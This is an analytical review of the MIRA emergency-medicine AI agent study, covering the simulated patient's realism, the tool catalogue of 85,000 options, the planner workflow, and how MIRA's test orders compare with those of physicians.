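The referee who had asked for altered patients raised a deeper objection in the second round, calling the patient agent a "perfect historian". In medicine, a historian is the person who tells the doctor the patient's history. A discharge letter is a coherent story that a doctor wrote afterwards, with the confusion already sorted out. A simulated patient built from it will probably describe symptoms more clearly and logically than a real one, which may make MIRA's results too good. The same referee had earlier complained that this setup turns history taking into extracting known facts, when doctors have to gather them under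 uncertainty.

The team replied that there is no accepted measure of how clearly real emergency patients talk. Doctors also affect how patients tell their story. The team cites research in which emergency doctors interrupted patients after about 12 seconds on average, and only about a fifth of patients finished their opening statement. A real history therefore emerges through questions and answers, as it does with the patient agent.

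To test the objection, the team analysed 80 of MIRA's conversations, ten for each diagnosis. They split the patient's side into 1,344 utterances, each a single complete thought such as a sentence or a short "okay". A physician and a language model, both given the correct diagnosis, then marked whether each utterance was relevant to it. The share of relevant utterances ranged from 22% to 43%, depending on the diagnosis and the judge, and was lowest for pneumonia and highest for pancreatitis. In appendicitis, all the relevant information had come out by the middle of the conversation, while in diverticulitis, pancreatitis and pulmonary embolism it kept coming until the end. The team concluded that the patient agent doesn't reveal the diagnosis all at once at the start.

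The instructions practically guarantee that the patient's information arrives in pieces. The patient agent may give only one to three sentences at a time, and MIRA's instructions limit it to two questions at once. The share of relevant utterances is a poor measure of clarity. "Thank you, doctor" and a remark about an unrelated headache both count as irrelevant, but a patient could say both and still describe the important pain in perfect order. The referee's concern was how clear the relevant statements are, which the analysis of relevant utterances didn't measure. The team calls that analysis exploratory and did not use it in any main result.

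The consistency experiment gives the objection some support. The patient agent contradicted itself in fewer than 1% of pairs. That consistency is excellent for a test that others need to repeat, but it seems unrealistic. A real patient may tell the nurse that the pain began yesterday and the doctor that it began on Sunday. People forget operations, mix up the names of their pills or leave out how much they drink. Few patients can recite more than 20 medicines with the correct doses.

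The team's best defence is that MIRA and the physicians questioned the same patient, so neither side had an unfair advantage. This supports the comparison more than it supports MIRA's absolute accuracy, which could still be too high. The comparison may not be completely fair either, because experienced doctors learn to notice when a story doesn't add up and to get a usable history from someone who is frightened or confused. A patient who answers every question clearly gives them little chance to use that skill, and a chat window also removes the patient's face and voice. We don't know whether MIRA would keep its lead with less helpful patients.

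### Actors and real patients

The referee had suggested trained actors, whom Google used to test AMIE. As with the proposed live experiment, the team preferred a method others could repeat on hundreds of cases, and it points out that the AMIE study had only 159. It also objects that actors work from prepared scripts that contain the diagnosis, and that AMIE's actors included medical students and residents, who may well describe symptoms more neatly than most patients do.

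These are fair points, and other research supports the last one. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), in which online participants discussed simulated health scenarios with language models, cautions that the participants may have shown less emotion because less was at stake than in real use. Actors would still add something the MIRA study lacks, because a person can misunderstand a question or react to a cold reply in ways the instructions don't specify.

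Actors could also be a standard for judging the patient agent. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares the dialogue of virtual patients with that of actors who play patients for medical training. It uses actors, an admittedly imperfect substitute, because privacy rules make conversations with real patients hard to obtain. A similar comparison for MIRA's patient agent would address the referee's concern about clarity more directly than counting relevant utterances.

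A referee asked the team to have the physicians who used the sandbox rate the realism of the dialogue from 1 to 10. The team declined because too much time had passed for the physicians to remember it reliably, but plans to include such a survey in future studies. It also argued that the physicians' ability to complete the cases was an implicit sign of realism. This is weak evidence, because a doctor can finish a case with a simulated patient who sounds nothing like a real one.

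An easier experiment would be to make the patient agent less reliable. The team suggests that other researchers use its code to add hesitation, omissions and inconsistent answers while leaving the rest of the sandbox unchanged. This would test the objection much more directly than the six altered patients did, since none of them was forgetful or unreliable about the facts. Researchers could increase the confusion step by step to see when MIRA's accuracy starts to fall and whether the physicians' accuracy falls before or after MIRA's.

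The referee eventually accepted that the team had done what it could in a simulation, but said that only a prospective trial, which follows new patients as they arrive, could fully remove the limitation. The team agrees that such a trial would be the definitive test.

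## The tools and the count of 85,000 options

MIRA talks to the patient in ordinary text but has to call a tool for everything else. The supplementary information to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* lists the tools and their parameters, and gives the number of options for each parameter that has a fixed list of values.

| Tool | What it does | What MIRA fills in |
|---|---|---|
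| Patient History | Looks up earlier visits and outside reports | Nothing |
| Physical Examination | Retrieves the recorded findings | Nothing |
| Blood | Requests blood tests | Any selection from 246 values |
| Urine | Requests urine tests | Any selection from 28 values |
| Microbiology | Requests cultures and other tests for infections | Any selection from 176 tests |
| Imaging | Requests a scan or related examination | Modality (16 values), body region (19 values), free-text note |
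| Procedure Search | Searches 85,257 procedure names and returns up to ten | A search phrase |
| Procedure | Requests an operation or other treatment | One exact name from the search |
| Medication | Prescribes drugs | Route (33 values), time unit (7 values); open fields for drug name, dose, dose unit, period and frequency |
| Plan | Returns a structured list of next steps | Nothing |
| Admission | Ends the emergency visit and admits the patient | Diagnosis in free text |
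| CloseCase | Ends the emergency visit with a choice of outcome | Admission or discharge; diagnosis and reasoning in free text |

Six of these tools place orders: Blood, Urine, Microbiology, Imaging, Procedure and Medication.

Besides X-rays, CT and MRI, the imaging list includes paracentesis, in which a doctor drains fluid from the abdomen with a needle. It also includes ERCP, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the mouth to reach the bile ducts and can remove a gallstone from them. One of the 19 regions, "Venous", stands for an ultrasound of the leg veins, the usual way to look for a clot there.

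### Eleven tools or twelve

The table has 12 rows, but accounts of the study usually give 11 tools. For example, the cardiologist Eric Topol writes in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA had 11 tools and more than 85,000 "action options".

CloseCase almost certainly explains the difference. The Boston hospital had admitted every patient in the main study, so the Admission tool takes only a diagnosis and has no option for discharge. After two referees asked about patients who don't need a hospital bed, the team built a separate test of 80 cases in which MIRA had to choose between admission and discharge. CloseCase is the only tool with a field for that choice. According to the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the other tools stayed the same in this test.

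Admission and CloseCase both end the visit, so presumably one replaced the other and MIRA never had all twelve tools at once. In most cases it had ten, because the team provided Patient History only for the 23 patients with pancreatic cancer.

### Where the number comes from

The fixed lists in the eleven tools add up to 85,782 values. The procedure catalogue accounts for 85,257 of them, or 99.4%. The other 525 are blood tests, urine tests, microbiology tests, scans, body regions, drug routes and time units.

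The catalogue very probably comes from MIMIC-IV's own dictionary of procedure codes, although the supplementary information doesn't name its source. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of the period that MIRA's cases come from, so the database needs the procedure codes of both versions. ICD-9 has just under 4,000 and ICD-10 well over 70,000, which together come close to the size of MIRA's catalogue. The examples in the tool table also include typical ICD-9 wording, such as "Other anterior resection of rectum" and "Pancreatic transplant, not otherwise specified", and a caption to the procedure results refers to ICD procedure codes.

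If that is right, most of the 85,000 options are codes that hospital staff use after an operation to report what the surgeon did. For example, ICD-9 uses "other" resection of the rectum for operations that don't fit a more specific entry, and no surgeon would request an operation by that name.

The list of blood values also seems to come from results rather than an order form. It includes Howell-Jolly bodies, small remnants of a cell nucleus that laboratory staff sometimes see in red blood cells under the microscope. A doctor who wanted to check for them would order a blood smear.

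The catalogue covers far fewer than 85,257 different treatments, because many procedure names differ only slightly and some describe the same operation. ICD-10 has separate codes, for example, for open and keyhole versions of an operation and for different devices that a surgeon may leave in the body. The catalogue also includes both versions of ICD, so the same operation can appear under two names. The team's instructions for the LLM judge that compared procedures include "laparoscopic cholecystectomy" and "resection of gallbladder, percutaneous endoscopic approach", which both mean keyhole removal of the gallbladder.

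### Possible orders and real decisions

MIRA could place far more than 85,000 different orders. It can request any combination of the 246 blood values in a single call. Each value is either included or not, so there are 2^246 combinations, a number with 75 digits. The 28 urine values alone allow about 268 million combinations. Drug orders have no set total because MIRA types the name and dose itself.

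The figure of 85,000 options greatly overstates how difficult MIRA's decisions are. In the 311 cases that the physicians also worked through, the chart reference contains 224 procedures for 137 patients. Even if all of these had different names, they would make up less than 0.3% of the catalogue. The other 174 patients had no recorded procedure.

The count of 85,000 treatments is a poor measure of MIRA's skill, because MIRA sees no more than ten names per search. A doctor whose patient has appendicitis also considers only a few options. She decides whether the patient needs an operation and, if so, which of two or three kinds. The huge number of possible blood test combinations is no better as a measure, because most of them are senseless or differ from a good request by one unimportant value.

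The figure is accurate as a count of the options available. The team uses it that way in the peer review file, where it points out that MIRA and the physicians had identical catalogues with over 85,000 options. But MIRA's ordinary choices, such as which blood tests to run or which body part to scan, come from lists of a few hundred values at most, so a phrase like "action options" could easily make readers think that it picks the right action out of 85,000 at every step.

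### Finding one operation in the catalogue

A tool's description, which a model receives along with its instructions, can easily include a list of 28 urine values, but a list of 85,257 procedures is too long. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At only five tokens per name, the procedure list would take up more than 400,000 tokens, and GPT-4o can handle 128,000 at a time. MIRA avoids this problem by searching the list before ordering a procedure.

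Suppose a CT report describes an inflamed appendix, and MIRA's plan is to have it removed. MIRA calls Procedure Search with a phrase such as "appendectomy", the medical term for this operation. The tool returns up to ten names. If the catalogue does consist of ICD codes, they could include these:

| Name in the catalogue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Laparoscopic appendectomy | Keyhole removal of the appendix |
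| Resection of appendix, percutaneous endoscopic approach | The same operation under its ICD-10 name |
| Other appendectomy | Usually removal through a larger cut |
| Laparoscopic incidental appendectomy | Keyhole removal of the appendix in the course of another operation |
| Drainage of appendiceal abscess | Draining a pocket of pus near the appendix |

MIRA then calls the Procedure tool with one of the names, copied exactly. For an uncomplicated case, "Laparoscopic appendectomy" is the natural choice. "Keyhole appendix surgery" isn't in the catalogue, although it means the same thing. If none of the ten names fits, MIRA should search again or skip the procedure, according to the tool's description.

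The wording of a search can determine what MIRA finds. If the search only matched words, "appendectomy" would miss the ICD-10 names, which avoid such terms, and "resection of appendix" would miss the ICD-9 names. This hardly matters for the appendix, because either name leads to the right operation. MIRA's request matched the recorded procedure directly in 33 of 37 appendicitis cases and was equivalent to it in the other four.

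Larger operations can need several codes. In the Whipple operation, a common treatment for pancreatic cancer, the surgeon removes the head of the pancreas and parts of the neighbouring organs. ICD-9 has a single code for it, but ICD-10 splits it into several codes for the different organs. That may be one reason the chart reference lists 73 procedures for 21 patients with pancreatic cancer. The team's instructions partly allow for this by letting the LLM judge match one request to several recorded procedures.

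ERCP causes a different problem because MIRA could order it in two ways. Under its instructions, MIRA should request ERCP through the Imaging tool, but an example in the LLM judge's instructions suggests that the procedure catalogue also contains it. A model that searched the catalogue for "ERCP" could therefore find a valid name and still use the wrong tool.

The physicians had the same catalogue but may have found it harder to use. The American code names probably appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data. The team describes its group of physicians, who had mixed levels of experience, as typical of German emergency departments, and German hospitals code operations with their own national system. A doctor could know which operation the patient needed but not the American term needed to find it.

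### What fixed lists can and cannot prevent

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. A model that writes its orders as free text might ask for a blood test that sounds real but doesn't exist. If the model has to choose from a fixed list, software can reject anything else before it reaches the laboratory. A list also prevents misspellings, makes clear which test the model means, and can catch some of the parameter mistakes that the weaker models made in the team's oncology study.

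In the peer review file, one referee, a surgeon, praised this part of the design, arguing that a model confined to a discrete set of actions has less opportunity to hallucinate and so is probably safer to use in medicine. The team agreed and added that orders chosen from such a set are also far easier to check.

The argument is convincing for tests and procedures but weaker for drugs, even though the referee used them as an example. The Medication tool has fixed lists for the route and the unit of time, but none for the drug's name or dose. Drug orders, which can harm a patient most quickly, therefore have the least protection. Software could catch an invented drug by comparing each typed name with RxNorm, but that check would miss a real drug ordered at ten times the right dose.

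Separate lists also can't ensure that the chosen values make sense together. "Mammogram" is one of the 16 modalities and "heel" is one of the 19 regions, so the lists allow a mammogram of the heel. They also allow a prescription for an antibiotic once a second, because the time units range from seconds to years. Programmers can exclude such combinations with simple rules.

The more serious mistakes use valid entries. "Laparoscopic incidental appendectomy" is a real entry, but it is the wrong one for a patient whose appendix is the reason for the operation. A chest CT is a valid order whether or not the patient needs one. MIRA also prescribed ondansetron, a drug for nausea, twice for one patient. Each prescription was valid, so the reviewer could see the mistake only by considering them together. Catching these errors requires information about the patient and the other orders, which no list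 of permitted values contains.

The team proposes several further safeguards that were not part of the system it tested. MIRA could fill in the orders and leave them pending until a physician edits and approves them. A second agent could check each order against the record, for example by looking up the patient's kidney function before accepting a drug that can damage the kidneys. The software could also block a repeat order for the same drug within a set time.

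The time limit is the easiest to build and would probably have stopped the second ondansetron order. A supervising agent or one-click physician approval could catch a wider range of mistakes, but both are less dependable. The agent can make its own errors, and approval protects patients only if physicians read the orders carefully.

The referee who praised the fixed lists was more sceptical about letting an agent order operations. The referee wrote that surgeons perform the operation and need to be convinced that it is right, though they would welcome help with the request form. The team moved some way towards this view in its reply, which lists alerting the on-call surgeons to a possible emergency, instead of requesting a particular operation, among the most promising first uses. An agent that worked this way would not need the procedure catalogue, so its fixed lists would contain about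 500 options.

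## How MIRA works through a case, step by step

Two sets of written instructions govern when MIRA uses its tools. One is for the model that talks to the patient and calls the tools, and the other is for the Plan tool, which gives that model its next steps. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* includes both in its supplementary information.

### The procedure

Each case begins with a single line stating the patient's main symptom. From there, MIRA's instructions amount to the following procedure:

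1. Take the history. Begin with open questions, then ask specific ones about symptoms, past illnesses, family history, medicines, allergies and lifestyle. Ask one or two questions at a time and wait for the answer. In pancreatic cancer cases, also look up earlier visits and outside reports.
2. Once the history is complete, call Plan.
3. Carry out every examination and test in the plan, and tell the patient what is happening.
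4. After calling all the diagnostic tools, call Plan again.
5. Treat the patient as the plan directs. Search the procedure catalogue before requesting an operation. Enter every medicine the patient needs, including those taken at home, even if some should be paused. Call Plan again if new information calls for a change.
6. Call Plan one last time and do whatever it still lists.
7. Explain everything to the patient and answer any questions.
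8. Close the case by admitting the patient with a diagnosis.

GPT-4o receives these steps as text and could in principle skip one. The team describes a software safeguard only for ending the case. After 20 turns of conversation, the software instructs MIRA to conclude, then forces it to call the Admission tool. The team never saw MIRA fail to close a case on its own.

MIRA has to explain its actions, but no step requires it to ask whether the patient agrees, so under these instructions it can request an operation the patient has not consented to.

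### The Plan tool runs on a different model

MIRA uses two models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. According to the methods section of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the Plan tool runs on o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it could not call tools, which may be why the team paired it with GPT-4o.

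The planner receives the whole conversation, all the results so far and a description of every tool. MIRA calls Plan without parameters, so it can't send the planner a specific question, such as whether a blood clot is likely. The planner considers possible diagnoses, looks for missing information and returns a list of actions with if-else conditions. For a patient with a cough and a fever, the plan might be to retrieve the examination findings, request specific blood values and order a chest CT, or a chest X-ray if there is no CT.

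Each action must include all the values the tool needs. The planner's instructions give "Starting intravenous antibiotics may help address any potential infection" as a bad example. The good example is an order for the antibiotics ceftriaxone (1 gram every 24 hours) and metronidazole (500 milligrams every 8 hours), both given intravenously, with separate fields for the dose, unit, interval and route.

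A plan this detailed leaves GPT-4o little to decide about tests and treatment. It mostly copies the plan's values into tool calls, and it must copy them in full because it is instructed to "strictly follow the plan". GPT-4o still chooses the questions for the patient, judges when the history is complete and enters the final diagnosis, but much of the medical reasoning after the history probably comes from o1-preview. The team did not report testing MIRA without the planner or with another model in its place, so each model's contribution is unknown.

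GPT-4o also has to fit the plan to the tools. For tests and scans, it can choose only from the fixed lists, because the software blocks any value outside them as GPT-4o writes the call. If the plan included a blood test that isn't on the list, GPT-4o would have to choose another or leave it out. The exact name matters less for procedures, because the catalogue search compares the meaning of phrases and can find an operation even if the plan calls it something else.

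### A pneumonia case from start to finish

The pneumonia patient from the earlier examples illustrates the whole procedure. The supplementary information includes the test requests and results but not the plans, so the planner's part below is inferred from its instructions.

**History.** MIRA questions the patient and learns about a cough, breathlessness, fever and the medicines taken at home. A lung infection is now likely, but a clot in the lung can cause similar symptoms. MIRA then calls Plan.

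**Examination.** MIRA retrieves the recorded findings, which include weak breath sounds on both sides. It must have done this before the CT, because it mentions the breath sounds in its note to the radiologist. Weak breath sounds fit pneumonia, but they can also mean fluid has collected around the lungs, and a scan can distinguish between the two.

**Blood tests.** MIRA requests a long list of values. The high white cell and neutrophil counts support an infection, but several other results are also abnormal:

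| Result | Value | Normal range | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen | 22.9 mg/dL | 6.0–20.0 | With the raised creatinine, weaker kidney function or too little fluid |
| Alanine aminotransferase | 59 IU/L | 0–40 | Mild irritation of the liver, from the infection or a drug, for example |
| Average size of red blood cells | 78 fL | 82–98 | With the low haemoglobin, possible iron deficiency |
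| Variation in red cell size | 18.4% | 10.5–15.5 | Also fits iron deficiency |

The kidney values matter immediately because the kidneys remove many antibiotics from the body, so the dose may have to be lower. The possible iron deficiency doesn't explain the cough, but a doctor should look into it later. The team doesn't say in its description whether MIRA did anything about it.

**Chest CT.** The CT shows a dense area in the upper left lung, which, together with the fever and the blood results, makes pneumonia by far the most likely diagnosis. Collapsed tissue at the base of both lungs may explain the weak breath sounds on both sides, as the CT shows no fluid that could.

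**Treatment and admission.** After getting these results, MIRA calls Plan again. It prescribes two antibiotics and the patient's usual medicines, with doses and instructions for each. The antibiotics are appropriate, according to the case description, which doesn't name them. The planner's instructions mention ceftriaxone and metronidazole, but only to illustrate the format. MIRA's instructions then require it to call Plan a last time and explain everything to the patient. It admits the patient with a diagnosis of pneumonia.

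In the main cases, MIRA had no separate tool for vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. It could learn these values only if they appeared in the examination notes or the patient mentioned them. The team added a vital-signs tool only for a later test of deciding between admission and discharge.

### What the decision traces show

For each of the eight diagnoses, the team drew a diagram of the order in which MIRA used its tools. Arrows show how often MIRA went from one tool to another, and loops show repeated use of the same tool. The usual order is history, examination, laboratory tests, imaging, treatment and admission, with calls to Plan in between.

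In appendicitis, for example, MIRA takes the history, makes a plan and reads the examination findings. It then orders blood tests and a scan, starts medication, finds and requests the operation, adjusts the drugs for surgery and admits the patient. In urinary tract infections, it orders urine tests and cultures after the examination and adds a scan only if necessary.

The team concludes that MIRA follows the same stepwise workflow as physicians, from simple tests to more invasive measures. That is an accurate description of the traces, but the instructions already determine much of this order:

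| Part of the visit | What the instructions prescribe | What the models choose |
|---|---|---|
| History | Comes first, with at most two questions at a time | The questions, and when to stop asking |
| Tests | Follow the first plan; comprehensive blood tests and the most accurate scan | The specific tests and their order |
| Treatment | Follows the tests; includes every home medicine by name | New drugs, doses and operations |
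| Ending | A last plan, an explanation, then admission | The diagnosis, and when to close the case |

The instructions don't explicitly require MIRA to examine the patient before ordering blood tests, or to order blood tests before a scan. That part of the sequence is therefore better evidence of what the models learned from medical texts, although the planner's instructions do list examinations, laboratory values and imaging in that order as examples of results. MIRA can also send several requests in one turn. If it orders blood tests and a scan together, the diagram may show one after the other even though the blood results didn't influence the decision to scan.

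MIRA doesn't follow the basic procedure in the same way for every patient. In urinary tract infections, it typically revises its plan after the examination, although its instructions require a new plan only after all the diagnostic steps. It skipped the physical examination most often in pancreatic cancer. The team thinks this is probably because many of these patients came for planned admissions and already had test results from earlier visits. Skipping the examination isn't necessarily good medicine, though, because a patient about to have major surgery still needs one.

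The instructions also affect which tests MIRA orders. For suspected pneumonia, doctors usually start with a chest X-ray, which is quicker and uses much less radiation than a CT. The planner's prompt includes an instruction to prefer the most accurate test, with the example that "CT Chest is more accurate than a Chest X-ray". MIRA's choice of a CT in the pneumonia case matches the prompt's recommendation, so it is little evidence of the model's own judgment.

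The same problem affects the comparison with physicians. The planner must suggest a comprehensive list of blood values, including those that emergency departments take routinely on admission. It must also list each home medicine separately and never use shorthand like "Request all pre-existing medication", which doctors often use. In the *Peer Review File*, the first referee objected that the large gap in recorded home medicines therefore measured compliance with a prompt, not clinical competence. The team later gave the physicians credit for the shorthand. The objection also applies to blood tests, because a doctor who orders only the values needed for a diagnosis matches fewer of the values in the chart.

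### Where the loop can fail

MIRA's most obvious weakness is its reliance on the plan. If the planner omits an important test, GPT-4o may still add it, but its instructions don't tell it to question a plan. Later calls to Plan could correct the omission, but the same model then processes largely the same conversation, so it may well repeat it. The planner also depends on what GPT-4o has asked. If GPT-4o hasn't asked about allergies, the planner has to detect the gap before it suggests a drug.

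Adding another model to check the work may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues gave their related agent a critic, a second agent that reviewed its list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, although the critic may have helped somewhat in pneumonia. The critic reviewed diagnoses rather than drug orders, so a model that checks drug orders could still be useful.

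MIRA may also repeat orders. The planner must not suggest anything MIRA has already done, but it must list again any values MIRA has left out, so it has to work out from a long conversation which orders already exist. If it overlooks one, MIRA will probably place it again. This could explain the duplicate ondansetron order, but the team doesn't report the cause.

MIRA can also stop too early. GPT-4o decides when the history is complete before the planner has seen the case, so it may move on without an important detail. The planner's instructions require it to balance suggesting comprehensive tests against recommending treatment as soon as the results are sufficient. MIRA must call Plan one last time before closing the case, which offers some protection because the call can reveal a missing test or drug.

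The loop also has no step for results that arrive after admission. Laboratories usually need a day or more to grow bacteria from a urine sample, and longer to test which antibiotics work against them. MIRA can have these results before it plans treatment in the sandbox, but on a ward it would have to start an antibiotic without them and return to the case later.

### The code and reruns with newer models

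The referees could not inspect the code in the first round of review. One found the GitHub link broken, and another had only the prompts, which were not enough to reproduce the experiments. The team replied that it had submitted the complete code with the manuscript. It had kept the code private because the documentation revealed the target diagnoses, which could have influenced the additional physicians it was recruiting. In later rounds, one referee skimmed the code, and another reviewed it and found no obvious mistakes.

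The published paper links to a GitHub repository with code for rebuilding the set of cases. The team promised to release the full code there under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and change it. To repeat the study exactly, researchers would also need permission to use MIMIC-IV and access to both OpenAI models, which the company can withdraw.

The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that the models behind MIRA and AMIE were already outdated when the papers appeared. Zhang and colleagues came closest to rerunning MIRA with newer models when they adapted its framework. GPT-5.2 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly. Of the four open-weight models they tested, Qwen-3.5 came closest to that with 90.0%, just ahead of GLM-5 with 89.7%. GPT-OSS was the weakest at 85.3%, and GLM-4.5-Air fell in between at 88.4%. Each figure is an average of five runs at the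 setting that worked best for that model.

The 551 cases are the original MIRA's 574 cases without the 23 patients who had pancreatic cancer, so the results can be roughly compared. MIRA diagnosed 510 of the 574 cases correctly (88.9%). Even if it was right about all 23 pancreatic cancer patients, it was right about at least 487 of the other 551 (88.4%). GPT-5.2 was therefore at most 2.3 percentage points better, although the two studies used different agents and scoring methods.

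So newer models seem to have gained little on these cases. One likely reason is that the scan reports make many of the diagnoses easy, while errors in the recorded diagnoses keep even a perfect agent below 100%. The difference was larger on a separate set of 2,400 cases with four abdominal diagnoses, where Qwen-3.5 reached 83.8% and Gemma-3, the previous best open-weight model, reached 70.5%. The study is not an independent confirmation of MIRA, since Ferber and Kather co-wrote it. Its main results concern diagnosis, so they don't show whether a newer model would prescribe better or choose better operations.

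Repeating the runs also helped identify the diagnoses most likely to be wrong. In about half of the cases, the agent gave nearly the same diagnosis every time, and in those cases it was right 98.9% of the time. A hospital could send the less consistent cases to a doctor. MIRA's team generally ran each analysis only once. They set GPT-4o to vary its wording as little as possible, but the simulated patient's answers and the plans could still differ from run to run. The published results therefore can't show which of MIRA's diagnoses would have changed on a second attempt.

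## Tests and procedures ordered, compared with doctors

The team compared MIRA's orders with what the Boston doctors had done for the same patients and with what ten other doctors ordered when working through the cases in the sandbox. MIRA's orders for blood tests and procedures were closer to the Boston charts than the ten doctors' orders were. How much credit MIRA deserves depends on the doctors' working conditions and on how the team scored the orders.

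### The doctors and their screen

The comparison covers 311 of the 574 cases: 45 each of cholecystitis, pulmonary embolism and urinary tract infection, 44 of diverticulitis, 43 of appendicitis, 42 of pancreatitis, 26 of pneumonia and 21 of pancreatic cancer. MIRA and two groups of doctors each worked through all 311, with one doctor per case in each group. Doctors handled an average of 78 cases each in the board-certified group and 52 in the mixed-experience group.

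The doctors questioned the same patient agent as MIRA did. A screenshot in the supplementary information to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* shows that the doctors saw test results in the same chat window as the patient's answers. MIRA had to finish within 20 turns of conversation, but the doctors had no limit.

At first, the team compared MIRA only with the mixed-experience group. In the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, all three referees who wrote reports objected that four residents and two specialists could not support a general claim that MIRA outperforms physicians. One asked for a comparison with board-certified emergency specialists. The team replied that Germany has no such certification. Residents a few years into their training provide most emergency care there, supervised by specialists in fields such as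 internal medicine, surgery and anaesthesiology, so the mixed-experience group resembles the doctors a German patient is likely to meet.

The team recruited four board-certified doctors with 7 to 11 years of experience, including some in emergency care, and repeated the whole comparison. According to EKFZ for Digital Health, the Heidelberg physicians in the evaluation included members of the medical oncology and surgery departments. Doctors from those departments may know more about pancreatic cancer than most emergency doctors do, but less about urinary tract infections.

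The team assigned each case to a single doctor because emergency departments don't pool several doctors' decisions about one patient. This gives each doctor's habits a lot of weight. If one of the four specialists sent nearly everyone for an ultrasound, that habit would affect about a quarter of the group's results. The team's statistical tests allow for chance differences between patients but not between doctors. They can therefore provide convincing evidence that MIRA differed from these ten doctors, but weaker evidence about doctors in general.

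### A task that suits software

The referee who is a surgeon raised a more basic objection. The doctors' task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human", so a better result for MIRA would not mean it could do a doctor's real work better. The team replied that both sides had the same information and the same catalogues, and that MIRA had the stricter limit on conversation. It said it had wanted to isolate the work done in the record, where emergency doctors spend much of their time. It agreed that the results do not apply to the rest of the job and toned down its conclusions.

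Both sides had the same options, as the team says, but using them took the doctors more effort. GPT-4o can write sixty test names into a request as easily as six, while a doctor has to find and tick each one in a list of about 250. The doctors also had no patient in front of them and knew that a forgotten test would harm nobody.

The physical examination figures suggest that this mattered. In 36 cases, MIRA retrieved the examination findings and the board-certified doctor did not, while the reverse happened in only 7. The result for the mixed-experience group was almost the same, at 35 cases to 8. Experienced doctors are unlikely to admit dozens of real patients with abdominal pain or breathlessness without examining them. In the sandbox, the examination is one item in a menu and easy to forget. If the setting made doctors skip even this step, it probably made them skip blood tests too.

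### What the chart can settle

For each kind of test, the team calculated coverage (also called recall), the share of the tests in the chart that MIRA or the doctor also requested. If the chart contains a chest X-ray and a CT of the abdomen, and a doctor orders only the CT, coverage is 50%.

The team acknowledges that the chart records only one of several reasonable ways to reach a diagnosis. Some blood values are in it only because they belong to a routine panel. The choice between an ultrasound and a CT may have depended on which machine was free or who was on duty. The Boston doctors may also have noticed something at the bedside that they never wrote down. High coverage therefore shows that an agent orders what this hospital ordered between 2008 and 2019, not that the patient needed those tests.

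Coverage also has no penalty for excess. An agent that requested every test in the catalogue would score 100%. To correct for this, the team used a second measure, the Tversky distance, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky. It compares two lists and counts three things: the items that match, the charted items that are missing from the order, and the extra items that are in the order but not in the chart. It then combines them as follows:

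distance = (a × missed + b × extra) / (matched + a × missed + b × extra)

A distance of 0 means the two lists are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The weights a and b set how much each kind of mistake counts. For procedures, the team made an extra item count twice as much as a missed one because it wanted the score to explicitly penalise over-ordering.

Suppose a chart contains ten items. A cautious doctor orders five of them and nothing else, while a thorough doctor orders eight of them and four that are not in the chart.

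| | Matched | Missed | Extra | Coverage | Distance if extras count double (a = 1, b = 2) | Distance if both count equally (a = 1, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious doctor | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Thorough doctor | 8 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 10/18 = 0.56 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

The thorough doctor has much higher coverage. That doctor's orders are also closer to the chart when the weights are equal, but the cautious doctor's are slightly closer when extra orders get double weight. The choice of weights is a judgment about how bad unnecessary orders are, and it can change which doctor ranks higher.

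When the chart contains no procedure, as for 174 of the 311 patients, the formula also gives any order the maximum distance of 1, so a doctor who requests one unnecessary operation scores the same as one who requests five. It is therefore useful to look at missed and extra items separately as well.

### Blood tests

MIRA exceeded the doctors most in ordering blood tests. The charts contain an average of about 36 blood values per patient from the first 24 hours. MIRA requested about half of them, and the doctors requested a third or less.

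| | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed-experience group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charted blood values requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Extra values, relative to the number in the chart (median) | 13% | 9% | 8% |

MIRA had about 18 matching values on a typical chart, compared with 10 for the board-certified group and 12 for the mixed-experience group. It missed fewer values than the board-certified doctor in 275 of the 311 cases and more in 29. Against the mixed-experience group, it missed fewer in 204 cases and more in 93. MIRA's lead over the board-certified group was statistically significant for all eight diagnoses, but its lead over the mixed-experience group was significant only for appendicitis and diverticulitis after correction for the number of comparisons.

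These differences are too large and regular to be chance, but they are poor evidence that MIRA chooses blood tests better. The board-certified doctors covered less of the chart than the mixed-experience group but diagnosed more accurately. If coverage measured skill, the more experienced doctors should have covered more.

The lack of panels in the sandbox is a more likely explanation. A doctor who wanted to check for infection might tick only the white cell count and haemoglobin. The other ten or so values in a complete blood count are then scored as missed, including the average size of the red cells, which rarely matters for a patient with suspected appendicitis. MIRA was told to give a comprehensive list, so it reproduced much of the panel.

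### Scans

The imaging results are more mixed. The doctors missed fewer of the charted scans than MIRA did, but they also ordered more scans that aren't in the chart.

| Cases out of 311 | Compared with board-certified group | Compared with mixed-experience group |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA missed fewer charted scans | 22 | 18 |
| The doctor missed fewer charted scans | 46 | 42 |
| MIRA ordered fewer extra scans | 130 | 117 |
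| The doctor ordered fewer extra scans | 22 | 39 |

In most cases, MIRA and the doctor covered the charted scans equally well. The doctors' lead in the remaining cases was statistically significant for both groups. The difference in extra scans, those not in the chart, was much larger. In the median case, the board-certified doctors ordered one extra scan for every charted scan, the mixed-experience group ordered one for every two charted scans, and MIRA ordered none. MIRA was closer to the charts on the Tversky distance, which combines missed and extra scans.

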